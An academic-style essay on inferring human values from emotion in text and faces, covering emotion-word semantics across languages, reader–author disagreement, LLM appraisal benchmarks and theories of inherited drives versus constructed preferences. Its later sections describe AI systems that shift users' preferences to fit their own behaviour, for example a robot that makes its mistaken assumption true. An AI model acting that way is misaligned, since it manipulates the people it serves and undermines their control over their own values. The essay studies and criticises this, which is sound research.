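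The ban also depends on the kind of data. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. The article containing the ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as limited to it. Under those guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions through their voices, though it may track its customers'. The ban does not cover an employer who analyses the wording of staff emails for signs of anger, because written words are not biometric data.

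## Learning values from what people write

Someone who sees a scowl has to guess what caused it, but people who write about their emotions usually mention the cause and sometimes explain why it matters to them. A woman who writes "I'm furious they cancelled the bus" names her emotion and the event she is reacting to, and her use of "they" suggests that she blames somebody. A machine can learn a good deal about what she values from the event and the blame, but very little from the word "furious".

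### Furious about a bus

Suppose first that the machine knows only that she posted something angry. It can infer that something unwelcome happened and that she probably holds someone responsible, but most people are angry about something in any given week. As an invented example, say 10 per cent of people in her town depend on the bus. In the week of the cancellation, 68 per cent of them post something angry, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. The label "angry" then raises the probability that she depends on the bus only from 10 per cent to 11.

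If 20 per cent of people who depend on the bus would complain angrily about the cancellation, and only 1 per cent of everyone else would, the probability that the writer depends on the bus rises to 69 per cent once the machine reads the message.

The machine still can't infer what she wants done. "Cancelled the bus" could mean this morning's 8.15 or the whole route. If she adds that her mother can no longer get to dialysis, a regular lift would solve the problem. If she adds instead that the council promised in March to keep the route, a lift would get her to work but leave her as angry as before, because she wants the council to keep its word. The emotion and the event are the same in both cases, and only her appraisal of the event differs.

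The emotion word does matter a little. If she had written "I'm relieved they cancelled the bus", the machine should infer the opposite, perhaps that the noise of the bus bothered her. "Furious" also suggests blame in a way that "gutted" does not, though people call themselves furious about things that barely annoy them. But the machine would have learned more than it did from the original if she had written "They cancelled the bus and now Mum can't get to dialysis", which has no emotion word.

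### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

A machine that reads many languages might treat "anger" and its dictionary translations as names for one thing. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such words have the same meaning by looking at colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. Persian *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while *dard*, in a dialect of the Caucasian language Dargwa, covers grief and anxiety. Languages often do this with concepts their speakers find similar. For example, they are more likely to have one word for water and sea than one for water and sun.

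Jackson and colleagues searched a database of 2,474 languages for words that covered more than one concept, focusing on 24 emotion concepts. They drew a network of emotions for each of 20 language families. The link between two emotions was stronger when more languages in the family used one word for both. They then used a computer to find clusters of closely linked emotions, and compared pairs of families using a score that is 1 if the clusters are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

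The average score was 0.09, or 0.22 when the researchers counted only the pairs of families that were more alike than chance would explain. Imprecise dictionaries could have produced some of this variation, but they should also have affected colour words, which scored 0.35 and 0.41 on the same two measures. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

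The families had more in common at a coarser level. Jackson and colleagues compared six properties as predictors of the clusters, including how certain, dominant or sociable each emotion seems. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal was the best in the other six. The remaining properties did much worse. The test probably favoured valence and arousal somewhat, because it measured how well each property separated the emotions from neutral words such as "ordinary" and "impartial", which are neither pleasant nor stirring. But clusters also seldom mixed pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones, which is harder to explain by this bias.

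Constructionists, including Lindquist, one of the researchers, had predicted this combination. If people learn emotion concepts from those around them, the concepts should vary, and neighbouring societies should have similar ones. Language families that were closer together did have more similar clusters, although distance accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Constructionists also expected valence and arousal to be common to all the families, because every human brain has to regulate a body.

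Basic emotion theorists can answer that emotion words need not match emotions one to one. English speakers use "love" for their feelings about both their children and pizza without confusing the two. Two emotions may also share a word because they tend to occur together, as grief and regret do after a death. This reply is fair, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants to build a machine on basic emotion theory. If words do not match the inherited emotions, the machine cannot use them to tell which inherited emotion a writer had.

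Either way, a machine can translate "pleasant" and "unpleasant" more safely than "anxiety". If a woman uses the word that covers both pity and love to describe her feeling for a neighbour, the machine needs information about what he has done or suffered to infer whether she wants to help him or marry him.

### What writers feel and what readers think they feel

Researchers usually train programs to recognize emotion in text by paying strangers to label it, because finding the authors and asking them is slow and expensive. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well this works. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who chose the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and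 three differed on at least two of these.

The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines how many of the author's emotions a reader found with how many of the reader's labels were right. A perfect score is 1. Readers who resembled the author scored 0.32, those who did not scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40. The models did better because they found more of the authors' emotions, 50 per cent compared with 29 per cent for the similar readers. Only 38 per cent of the models' labels were right, the same share as for the similar readers. Some posts gave readers almost no clues to the author's emotions. For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

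A list of 27 emotions makes disagreement likely, but readers also disagree when the list is shorter. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) used six emotions in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*. They asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland for posts that combined text and an image, and asked them to describe the event behind each post, the emotion they had felt and the emotion they had expressed. Three readers then tried to give the same answers as the post's author for each of 1,440 posts. For the emotion expressed, the average agreement score between a reader and the author was 0.47, while the score between two readers was 0.57.

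So readers agree with one another more than they agree with the person who wrote the post. This is a problem because researchers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign that the labels are good, and readers who share a misunderstanding will also agree. Taking a majority vote among the three raised the score only to 0.48.

The readers' main difficulty was working out what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues measured how closely each reader's description of the event matched the author's. Readers scored 0.34 on the emotion in the quarter of cases with the worst match and 0.61 in the quarter with the best. Clear posts may make both the event and the emotion easier to identify, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. A program trained on the posts' text scored 0.50, while one trained on the authors' event descriptions scored 0.60, even though the researchers had deleted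 the name of the target emotion from those descriptions.

Understanding the event helped readers less in judging how relevant it was to the author's goals, which is the question that matters most for learning values. Readers also guessed the author's appraisals on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the worst and best quarters, their typical error fell from 1.68 to 1.35 for whether the event had helped or harmed the author's goals, but only from 1.82 to 1.67 for how relevant it was to those goals. A reader who knows exactly which bus the council cancelled can be fairly sure that the woman did not want this, and still have little idea how much it mattered to her.

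In about 10 per cent of posts, the main emotion the author expressed differed from the main emotion they felt, and readers did much worse on these posts. Authors tended to leave out unpleasant emotions, which is consistent with Ekman's display rules.

More encouraging results come from speech. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether programs trained on strangers' ratings of podcasts could predict how other speakers had rated their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.3 for valence and about 0 for arousal in a set of unrehearsed monologues. But for the passages that seemed most personally significant to the speaker, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A language model selected these passages, and it was also among the best at predicting valence, so the result needs checking with speakers'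 own judgements of significance. If the result is confirmed, outsiders are best at reading people's feelings about the things those people care about most.

### Mixed feelings that add up to nothing

Programs can also score the wording of a text by counting each sentence as positive or negative. The result depends on how the program combines the sentence scores. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes an analysis of 351,734 posts about relationships that was published in *Acta Psychologica* that August. Kim wanted to know whether people who write more complex narratives also express stronger emotion.

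The first measure of emotional strength added up the scores of the positive and negative sentences and ignored the sign of the total. It had a very weak negative correlation with complexity (−0.061). But opposite scores cancel out in this measure. If someone writes "I adore him" and "I can't stand his drinking", and the program scores them +0.8 and −0.8, the total is zero. Kim then averaged the size of each sentence's score regardless of sign, which would give 0.8 here, and the correlation became weakly positive (0.186). It was 0.220 with a version that gives extra weight to the strongest sentences.

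Even the highest of these figures explains less than 5 per cent of the variation, so a machine should not assume that a long, elaborate complaint reflects strong feeling. The bigger danger is that positive and negative feelings cancel out in a single score. The woman who adores her partner and hates his drinking wants him to stay and to stop drinking, and a program that records her as indifferent misses both wishes. Scoring her feelings about her partner and his drinking separately would avoid this.

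None of the measures shows what the writers felt. The posts came from public advice forums, and software inferred the emotion from the words, as Kim (2026) explains in an earlier paper on the same posts, *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives*. Kim also had GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025, write 1,000 narratives. The range of combinations of complexity and emotional intensity was about 1.7 times as large in people's posts as in the model's narratives. The model rarely produced posts that described something terrible in a few plain words. A different prompt might have produced more variety, but the result is a reason to be careful about training a value learner on invented stories.

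### What language models learn about emotion

Language models read far more of this material than any person could, and are now about as good as human readers at some parts of the task. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real emotional events from people in the UK and the United States. The writers explained how they saw the event, including whether it was what they wanted and who was responsible, then rated it on 22 appraisals and chose their emotions from a list. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers and six language models tried to give the writer's answers.

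Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models on several measures, predicted the writers' appraisals more accurately than the strangers did. It was also better than the strangers at identifying negative emotions (0.64 compared with 0.56) but worse at identifying positive ones (0.49 compared with 0.62). The models in general often missed hope and gratitude, and they had the most trouble judging who was accountable, how much control the person had and how certain the situation was. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports a similar weakness in older models, which could link emotions to whether an event helped someone's goals but not reliably to who was to blame. Such a model would infer that the woman did not want the bus cancelled, but it might be wrong about whether she blames the driver, the bus company or the council, and so about whom she wants to act.

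Sun and colleagues also found that all six models predicted the appraisals better when given the writer's own explanation of the event. Most did worse when given an explanation they had generated themselves, apparently in part because the models exaggerated the emotion. This is a good reason to ask people why they are upset instead of having a model reason about it at length.

In another test, the researchers replaced the writer's explanation with that of a stranger who had seen the event differently. The stronger models' predictions changed in the right direction. EmoLLaMa, a model trained specifically on emotion data, hardly changed its predictions, although it identified negative emotions nearly as well as the strangers did. A program can evidently pick plausible emotion words without making much use of the reasons for the emotions, and a value learner needs those reasons.

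Models may also treat emotions as more uniform and distinct than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked 72 Americans and eight language models to imagine everyday situations, each involving a named emotion, and rate them on 17 appraisals. A classifier then used the ratings to predict which of 15 emotions each situation involved. It scored 0.26 with the human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. Each model rated different cases of guilt much alike, and quite differently from cases of any other emotion. The models also resembled one another more than different groups of people did.

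Part of the difference may be noise, since on average fewer than four people rated each situation, though the researchers ran checks that allowed for this. In the one family of models they followed through training, cases of the same emotion were already too alike after the model had learned to predict ordinary text, before it was trained to be an assistant. Perhaps people write mostly about typical anger and guilt, or perhaps learning to predict the next word smooths out the unusual cases. Either way, a model given the word "furious" may predict the usual wish to hit back, even when the writer would settle for an apology.

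In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. They had the model write thousands of short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity as it processed that emotion's stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, which they could look for in the model's activity on other text.

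The patterns appeared even when nobody named an emotion. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol for pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user still claimed to feel great. The model was therefore responding to what had happened as well as to the feeling the user described. A value learner needs to do the same, because a program that relied only on the stated feeling would treat the overdose as a good outcome.

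The main differences between the patterns corresponded to valence and, less closely, arousal. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model considered an activity made the model more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern made it less likely to. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

### Whether success with text supports construction

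A language model can predict from a story that someone on a ledge will be afraid, even though it has no heart that can race and no inherited fear of falling. This ability alone does not show that emotions come from concepts people learn largely through words, as constructionists argue.

The success of these models shows that text contains enough information to learn when people call themselves afraid. This is evidence against the view that a learner needs an inborn template of fear to acquire the concept. But basic emotion theorists don't have to hold that view. Byrnes, for example, combines innate reactions with learned concepts.

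Language models learn from text written by people with bodies. If those people inherited a fear program, their writing will describe its effects, such as pounding hearts at cliff edges and children who scream at dogs. A model trained on that writing will learn to predict fear whether the writers inherited it or constructed it. Models can also predict from text that people get sleepy at night and that stubbing a toe hurts, but this does not show that sleep and pain come from language. A model's success at predicting fear is about equally probable under basic emotion theory and constructed emotion, so it should not change anyone's confidence in either.

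The models also lack emotion concepts in Barrett's full sense, because the concepts she describes prepare the heart and muscles for action. And they learn from far more language than a child ever hears. A child may need less because she can draw on her own inherited reactions, or because she can connect words with what her body is doing. A model's performance cannot show which explanation is right.

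The internal structure of the models is no better as evidence. Valence and arousal organize both the patterns in Claude and the emotion vocabularies that Jackson and colleagues studied, but both findings come from human words. Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied Claude, were not surprised by their finding and expect much simpler programs to find a similar structure in the same stories. Basic emotion theorists should be equally cautious about the sharp boundaries between emotions that *Too Categorical to be Human* found in models, because the people in that study had much blurrier ones.

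A more informative experiment would remove the emotion words from the training text. The model would still read about what happened to people, what they did next and how their bodies reacted. If different events count as "fear" mainly because they share a word, as constructionists think, such a model should group events by situation, with falls in one place and exams in another. Basic emotion theorists would expect the model to still group at least the urgent kinds of fear together, and to do so in unrelated languages. The strongest evidence for their view would be a group that included falls, dogs and burglars but left out cases of anger that were equally unpleasant and agitating. Even then, constructionists could point out that people need to get out of danger in all three situations.

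## Inherited drives or learned values as the thing to be learned

A machine's inferences from a scowl or an angry post depend partly on P(V), its starting probabilities for what people want. Someone who thinks emotions are inherited might base P(V) on biology, reasoning that inherited emotions come with inherited wants. A constructionist would expect people to have less in common and would pay more attention to each person's history.

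### Mammalian values

Sarma and Hay imagine a robot that cooks for a family. It correctly works out that the cat is nutritious but misses what the cat means to the family, so it serves the cat for dinner. The robot makes this mistake because it started with too poor a picture of what people care about, not because anyone gave it a cruel goal.

Sarma and Hay divide human values into those we share with other mammals, the effects of human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. A machine learning human values would start with the mammalian ones, which they take from Panksepp's seven emotional systems, and work out the rest from people's behaviour, books and films. They expect this head start to reduce the number of examples the machine needs and to make practical some calculations that would otherwise take too long. They stress that mammalian values are only part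 of human values. In a later version, Sarma and colleagues add a layer of drives that humans have elaborated, including gift-giving, storytelling and belonging to groups.

Sarma and Hay also think it might help with disagreements. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may only want something spicy and the second may only want noodles, so Thai food would suit both. They suggest that compatible values underlie many conflicts between people and between cultures. Some conflicts surely are like this, but shared drives also cause conflicts. Two divorcing parents may fight over where the children live because both have a strong CARE system, and no arrangement will give both what they want.

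The proposal conflates two uses of mammalian drives. A machine could use them as assumptions about people, or its designers could build them in as the machine's own goals. Sarma and Hay write of "implicit priors" on people's values, which suggests the first use, but also of an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which suggests the second. The difference matters most for RAGE. A household robot should know that people lash out when thwarted, but it should not lash out itself. Value learning requires only the assumptions about people.

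### What a CARE system predicts

Knowing about CARE would help the cooking robot, because it would expect people to grow attached to animals they look after and would at least consider that the family might love the cat. But Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm an animal may be both companion and food. The robot cannot tell from CARE which of the rabbits are pets. It has to notice that one of them has a name and sleeps indoors.

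Panksepp's list is more useful for explaining people's motives than for predicting their choices, especially choices between two ways of caring. Suppose a mother can take a well-paid job abroad and send money home, or stay and put her children to bed every night. CARE gives her a reason to do either. If mothers with a strong CARE system are equally likely to choose either plan, knowing that she has one doesn't help predict her choice. The machine would learn more from how other mothers in her town have decided, or from how she talks about her own childhood.

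The starting assumption may also be wrong. Suppose the household robot is 99 per cent sure that people in distress want company, because PANIC/GRIEF drives mammals towards one another, but the woman at the desk would rather be alone. Each time the robot stays with her, she reacts in a way that is three times as likely if she wants solitude as if she wants company. A robot that had started at 50 per cent would be 90 per cent sure of her preference after two such reactions, but this one would need seven to be at least that sure. If its designers had given solitude a probability of zero, it would never learn her preference, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

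Assuming that people want company is still reasonable if 99 per cent of them do, since it saves time with nearly everyone. If only 70 per cent do, the robot will be wrong about three people in ten and slow to correct its mistake. Designers can't tell from the drive alone which figure is right. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they left out the competing theories of mammalian emotion. By 2018 Sarma and colleagues had begun collecting suggestions for studies to replicate, in line with their earlier call to check "linchpin" results first.

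### How drives could train values

Byrnes gives a fuller account of how inherited drives lead to particular values. In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch during a person's life and a part that doesn't. The learning part includes the cortex and the amygdala and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs innate behaviours such as laughing and sends reward signals that train the learning part. As a deliberately simple example, he suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards high social status. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* he argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these inherited rewards.

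Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains why evolution made food, warmth, play and exploration rewarding in themselves. Rewards for survival and reproduction would come far too late for a young animal to learn from.

An inherited reward does not determine what a person will end up wanting. Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt, because no inherited circuit represents debt. Byrnes thinks such goals arise from drives combined with what a person has learned. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses fear of spiders to show how the two might connect. A detector in the brainstem responds to a crude pattern of skittering movement and sets off a feeling of alarm. A system probably in or near the amygdala learns which thoughts go with the alarm. After that, hearing that there is a spider behind you is enough to make you jump, even though the brainstem cannot process English.

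Goslings are an extreme case. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes how a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can also be a boot or a box. Someone who understood the gosling's drive perfectly would still need to find out what it saw during those hours to know what it had become attached to.

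With people, the same drive might even produce opposite wishes. Byrnes proposes that a single inherited circuit makes us enjoy both the happiness of people we like and the suffering of people we hate. If so, a machine that assumed people wish others well because mammals have a CARE system would be wrong about what people wish for their enemies. To predict which wish a person has, it would need information about whom the person likes, which is learned. Byrnes is much less confident about this circuit than about the division of the brain, and calls his examples of social instincts speculative.

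Byrnes is more confident that people have an inherited drive to feel liked and admired. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them nothing else. He says he would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. These are everyday observations, and a learned habit that outlasted its usefulness could also explain them. Byrnes adds that the drive varies widely between people and seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths, so even if it is inherited, it may be a poor guide to what a particular person values.

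If Byrnes is right, a machine that looks for the "reward" behind someone's behaviour could find either the inherited signal that trained her or what she has come to care about. Suppose a woman went into nursing partly because people admired her for it, and now cares about her patients. A machine that served the original drive could arrange for strangers to flatter her, while one that served her learned values would help her look after her patients, which is what she would ask for. The machine needs to learn her values, though her drives can help it predict and explain them.

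### Expecting people to differ

Constructionists don't start with an empty P(V) either, since they expect valence and arousal to be common to all cultures, as Doyle and Lindquist (2017) note. Every human body also needs water, food and sleep, so a machine can safely assume that thirst is unpleasant everywhere. Beyond that, constructionists would expect people's wishes to depend on the concepts they use to make sense of their needs. For example, two men with the same fever may want opposite things because one has learned that sick people need visitors and the other that they need quiet.

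In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) extend Barrett's idea from emotions to values. They suggest treating human values as a category of highly varied cases, each tied to its cultural circumstances. For instance, respecting a grandmother might mean never contradicting her in one family and arguing with her as an equal in another. The extension from emotions to values is only an analogy, and they do not measure how much values vary. They contrast their view with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that all cultures share a fixed set of basic values that stay fairly constant through adult life, and that people differ in how they rank them.

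The two views may describe different levels of detail. Two neighbours can both value security even though one buys a gun and the other campaigns to ban guns. Schwartz could count this as one value, while Smart and colleagues could see two very different cases of it. A machine deciding how to help either neighbour needs to know how that neighbour pursues security.

It can also estimate from data how much people differ, without first choosing a theory. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, people's wish for company when they are ill averages 7. The robot has three readings of one woman's wish, which average 3. A standard formula combines the two:

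estimate = 7 + w × (3 − 7), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation between people, σ is the standard deviation of the error in one reading, and n is the number of readings. If σ is 2 and people differ little, with τ equal to 1, the best estimate for this woman is 5.3, which depends heavily on what other people want. If τ is 3 instead, the estimate is 3.5, and the robot relies almost entirely on her own reactions. Someone who thinks this wish is mostly inherited might expect a small τ, and a constructionist a large one. Either could be right about company and wrong about something else, so the robot would need a separate estimate of τ for each thing people value.

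### Preferences that form when someone asks

The formula assumes that the woman has a settled wish and that the robot measures it with some error. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that people often have no such wish. They draw on a 1995 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic and a 2006 collection he edited with Sarah Lichtenstein. According to this work, people often form a preference while answering a question, from the comparisons and cues in front of them, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. Their preferences can depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive it rather than how many die, though the probabilities were identical.

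How a question is asked can therefore affect what someone says they want. "Shall I clear your desk?" and "Shall I move your papers?" may describe the same job and get different answers. A robot should record the question as part of the context and ask in more than one way. If the answers agree, the wording probably did not produce them.

Making a choice can also change a preference. People often come to place more value on what they chose and less on what they rejected. Kanwal and Tran note that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. A robot that asks a woman to pick a wallpaper may give her a preference she did not have, but asking whether she wants her daughter to be safe won't, because she already strongly wants that.

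Constructed preferences and constructed emotions have similar names, but neither implies the other. A woman's brain might construct each episode of anger afresh, with a scowl one day and silence the next, while she wants her papers in the same order for 20 years. Conversely, Byrnes believes in inherited drives and still expects preferences to depend on how people think about their options. His example in *Valence & Normativity* is going to the gym, which appeals to him when he thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution and puts him off when he thinks of it as a trip to somewhere loud, cold and smelly. In his model, the brain estimates how good a thought is by roughly adding up the values of its parts, so a question that draws attention to different parts can get a different answer. Experiments on framing are therefore not evidence for Barrett's theory of emotion, and a reliable facial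 signal of anger would not be evidence against Slovic's claim that preferences are constructed.

### Systems that change what they measure

One question may nudge a preference, but a system that someone uses every day for years can change their preferences much more. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that many leave this influence out. Of these papers, 79 per cent never define values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53 per cent treat values as static.

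The last figure is unreliable, because two readers of the same paper agreed only 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance, on whether it treated values as static or changing. Smart and colleagues also found their papers by following citations to four influential works, most of them about training AI on human feedback. That approach uses preferences by design, so the 82 per cent may reflect that approach more than alignment research as a whole.

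Kanwal and Tran try to put changing preferences into the mathematics. In their model, the next state of affairs depends on the present one and on what the system does:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is her beliefs. The system takes action a, and m is the way it presents information and options. The primes mark the next moment. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats θ as fixed and tries to infer it. In this model the system's own actions help determine θ, so it can succeed either by satisfying people's existing preferences or by changing those preferences to match what it does. Suppose the household robot wrongly assumes that the woman likes a bare desk, so it files her papers every night for a year. She may get used to the bare desk and come to prefer it, in which case the robot's behaviour will have made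 its assumption true.

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. They propose five limits on what a system may do. It should not set these layers against one another, and the person, looking back, should still endorse what happened. It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

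A manipulative system could pass the test of looking back, because the person judges by the preferences she has at the end, just as every member of a cult may be glad to have joined. The limit on shifting preferences should catch such cases, since it compares her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a tutoring program, a human teacher. But nobody can observe what one person would otherwise have come to want. The limit, as Kanwal and Tran define it, also compares averages, so a recommender that was equally likely to make someone much more or much less religious would show no average shift, even though it was certain to change her greatly.

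Leaving people as they are is not always the right baseline either. Kanwal and Tran accept that someone with an addiction may need a system to change what she wants. They also describe an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues, which allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in practice it might often be the only option that does.

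*Constructive Alignment* contains no experiments of its own, and it does not settle how to measure a shift in preferences or how large a shift to allow. Kanwal and Tran cite research on social media as evidence that systems influence people. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw altered the emotion they expressed, though this does not show that it changed what they value. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 elections in the United States became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. They were chosen at random, so the people who kept Facebook show roughly what the others would have been like if they had kept it too. Designers could estimate a baseline in the same way, at least for a group.

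### Whether there is a fact to learn

If people construct their preferences as they answer questions about them, and machines change those preferences in the process, there may seem to be nothing for a machine to learn. Bayes' rule is supposed to move the robot's estimate towards the true V, but V may not exist until somebody asks the person what they prefer.

This is probably right about some questions. A woman looking at two nearly identical shades of beige may have no preference between them. If so, a robot that is 70 per cent sure she likes the warmer one is estimating a preference that does not exist. The mistake matters little, because she will not mind much which shade she gets.

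But things that people build can be real and lasting. Nobody is born speaking Portuguese; children build it up from what they hear, and no two speakers have quite the same version. Yet it is a fact that a particular 40-year-old woman speaks it, and she will still speak it next year. Values can be like this too. Kanwal and Tran emphasize change, but they describe abstract values as relatively persistent.

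Researchers can find out how settled a preference is by asking again a month later in different words. If a patient wants the operation however her doctor describes it, her preference is settled. If she wants it only when the doctor quotes survival rates rather than death rates, researchers can still learn how her answer depends on the description. But her answers do not show which description a machine should use if it has to decide for her. Choosing one requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The patient could supply that assumption herself if someone showed her both descriptions and explained that they mean the same thing.

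Inherited drives would give a machine a steadier target than learned values, because recommender systems can't change those drives. But a woman on hunger strike still has a hunger drive, and a machine that fed her because of it would override what she values. Sarma and Hay leave open how far values that came from cultural history would survive in a machine built on mammalian values. If they didn't survive, the machine might disregard a person's religious fast or principled refusal to eat meat.

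A machine may need to know more than a person's settled preferences. After a year of the robot's filing, the woman may say she likes a bare desk no matter how or when anyone asks her. That preference is now a fact about her, but to tell whether the robot learned it or caused it, someone would need a record of what she wanted before the robot arrived.
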